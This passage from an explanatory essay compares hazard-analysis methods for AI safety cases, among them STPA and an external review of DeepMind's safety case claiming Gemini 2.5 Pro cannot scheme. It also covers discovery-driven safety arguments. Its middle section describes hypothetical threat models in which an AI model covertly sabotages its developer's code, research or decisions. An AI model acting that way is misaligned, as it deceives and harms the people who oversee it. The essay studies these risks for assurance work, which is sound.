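- A command to clear the model's memory might fail because of an ordinary programming error, and nothing in the design would confirm whether it had worked.
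- The design assumed that the human auditor's judgement was reliable and provided no second check on it.

The first of these causes lies in the company's management and the second in routine software. The analysis found both because it applies the same questions to every command, whoever gives it. An expert asked how a model might leak code would probably think about the model instead. Finding these other causes is useful because a company can fix an unclear line of authority more easily than it can fix a model.

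However, Mylius assumed that threat modelling had already produced 18 hazards, showed four of them and used STPA to add causes for one. The example therefore cannot show whether STPA would have found a hazard missing from the 18. The outline safety case was not meant to be complete, so finding gaps in it was a fairly easy test. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes.

The closest thing to a trial on a real system comes from ordinary software. Two Google engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google says that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The amount of work required is encouraging, but Google judged the benefit in hindsight, and everybody knew the service's purpose.

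### Three threat models and no hazard log

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months examining it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise the safety case's clear structure and its openness about its weak points, but are much less positive about how it lists hazards.

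DeepMind's safety case rests on three threat models, in which the AI model sabotages the company's code, its research or its decisions. Barrett and colleagues call these "a useful starting point". They found no traceable hazard log, no sign that DeepMind had followed a recognised method of hazard analysis, and no argument that the three threat models were enough. They add that such documents may exist inside DeepMind.

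Other omissions make the list hard to judge. The safety case does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to set their own threshold of roughly a billion dollars in losses, a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties. It covers "internal deployment" without specifying whether this means DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A model that helps a few researchers and one that helps maintain Android phones need very different hazard lists.

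While brainstorming, the reviewers identified a hazard that involves no scheming. Staff might hand over more and more work to a model that performs well, until nobody understands the software well enough to notice a mistake. This is the same over-reliance as on the hospital ward, but on a larger scale, and a list that begins with sabotage is unlikely to include it. The reviewers also point to ordinary errors, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. In other work, DeepMind had discussed harm from mistakes, but the reviewers could not tell whether the safety case was meant to cover it.

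DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and had the opportunity to comment on a draft. Barrett and colleagues do not report a reply to their criticisms, but the company had already given its view on one point elsewhere, writing that society should decide what counts as severe harm. It had also described its approach to misaligned models as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a decision to deploy a model, while acknowledging that the safety case may have been only research, and a research paper does not need a full hazard log. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, also helped to develop the assessment framework they used. A team with another framework might have weighed the gaps differently, though it would still have looked for a hazard log.

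There is still a good case for starting with threat models. A model with countless uses has too many hazards to list completely, and a long list can obscure the most serious ones, as happened with the hiking chatbot. Companies have few people to do this work, and some of the possible harms are enormous. A specific threat also gives testers something to measure. Mylius, who favours a systematic method, accepts that if threat modelling has identified hazards of particular concern, a company should concentrate on preventing those rather than try to cover every hazard.

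The weakness of DeepMind's list is that readers cannot see how its three entries were chosen. A team could start its hazard log with the same three and record who proposed them, which others it considered and why it set those aside. This would take little effort, and a reviewer could then challenge the choice without redoing the analysis.

### Discovery in place of a complete list

Lee and colleagues propose to stop claiming that a team has listed all the hazards in advance. In their "discovery-driven" pattern, the safety case instead sets limits on use, explains how the team dealt with each hazard it discovered, and estimates the risk that remains. For the discharge letters, the argument might run like this:

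1. The system can read only the notes of the patient concerned, and it cannot send a letter without a doctor's approval.
2. Testers discovered that drafts sometimes left out a medicine the hospital had stopped. The team traced this to very long notes and now supplies the list of medicines separately.
3. In 1,000 new test letters, the error did not recur, so its rate is probably below 0.3%.
4. Testing continues, staff report errors, and any change to the model triggers a new round of tests.

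This is more honest than claiming completeness, and it gives the team a reason to keep looking. It also resembles older practice, including the search for unknown scenarios under ISO 21448 and the indicators in UL 4600. The team still needs the initial list, because the third step only gives a rate for one error that somebody had already noticed. A tester who checks medicines will not see that the letters have become too technical for patients to follow. If the main discoveries come after release, patients encounter the hazards first. The argument therefore depends heavily on the limits in the first step, which are easier to enforce for a hospital's letter-writing system than for a model that anyone can use for any purpose.

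There is little evidence for the proposal. Lee and colleagues based their patterns on a review of 112 studies. At most a tenth of those studies linked the claims in a safety case to monitoring after release. The review documents this gap in current practice but doesn't show that the patterns fill it.

Their one case study concerns a government system for evaluating tenders, in which the language model GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% for a person and the model, and 3.0% for two people. If these are shares of the 200 tenders, the difference is less than one tender. Two reviewers can also agree on a bad decision, so consistency is a poor guide to hazards. More importantly, the study tests a different pattern, which is meant to show that a new system is no worse than the old one when nobody knows the right answers. It did not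 test the discovery-driven pattern, so it does not show how many hazards that pattern would find or miss.
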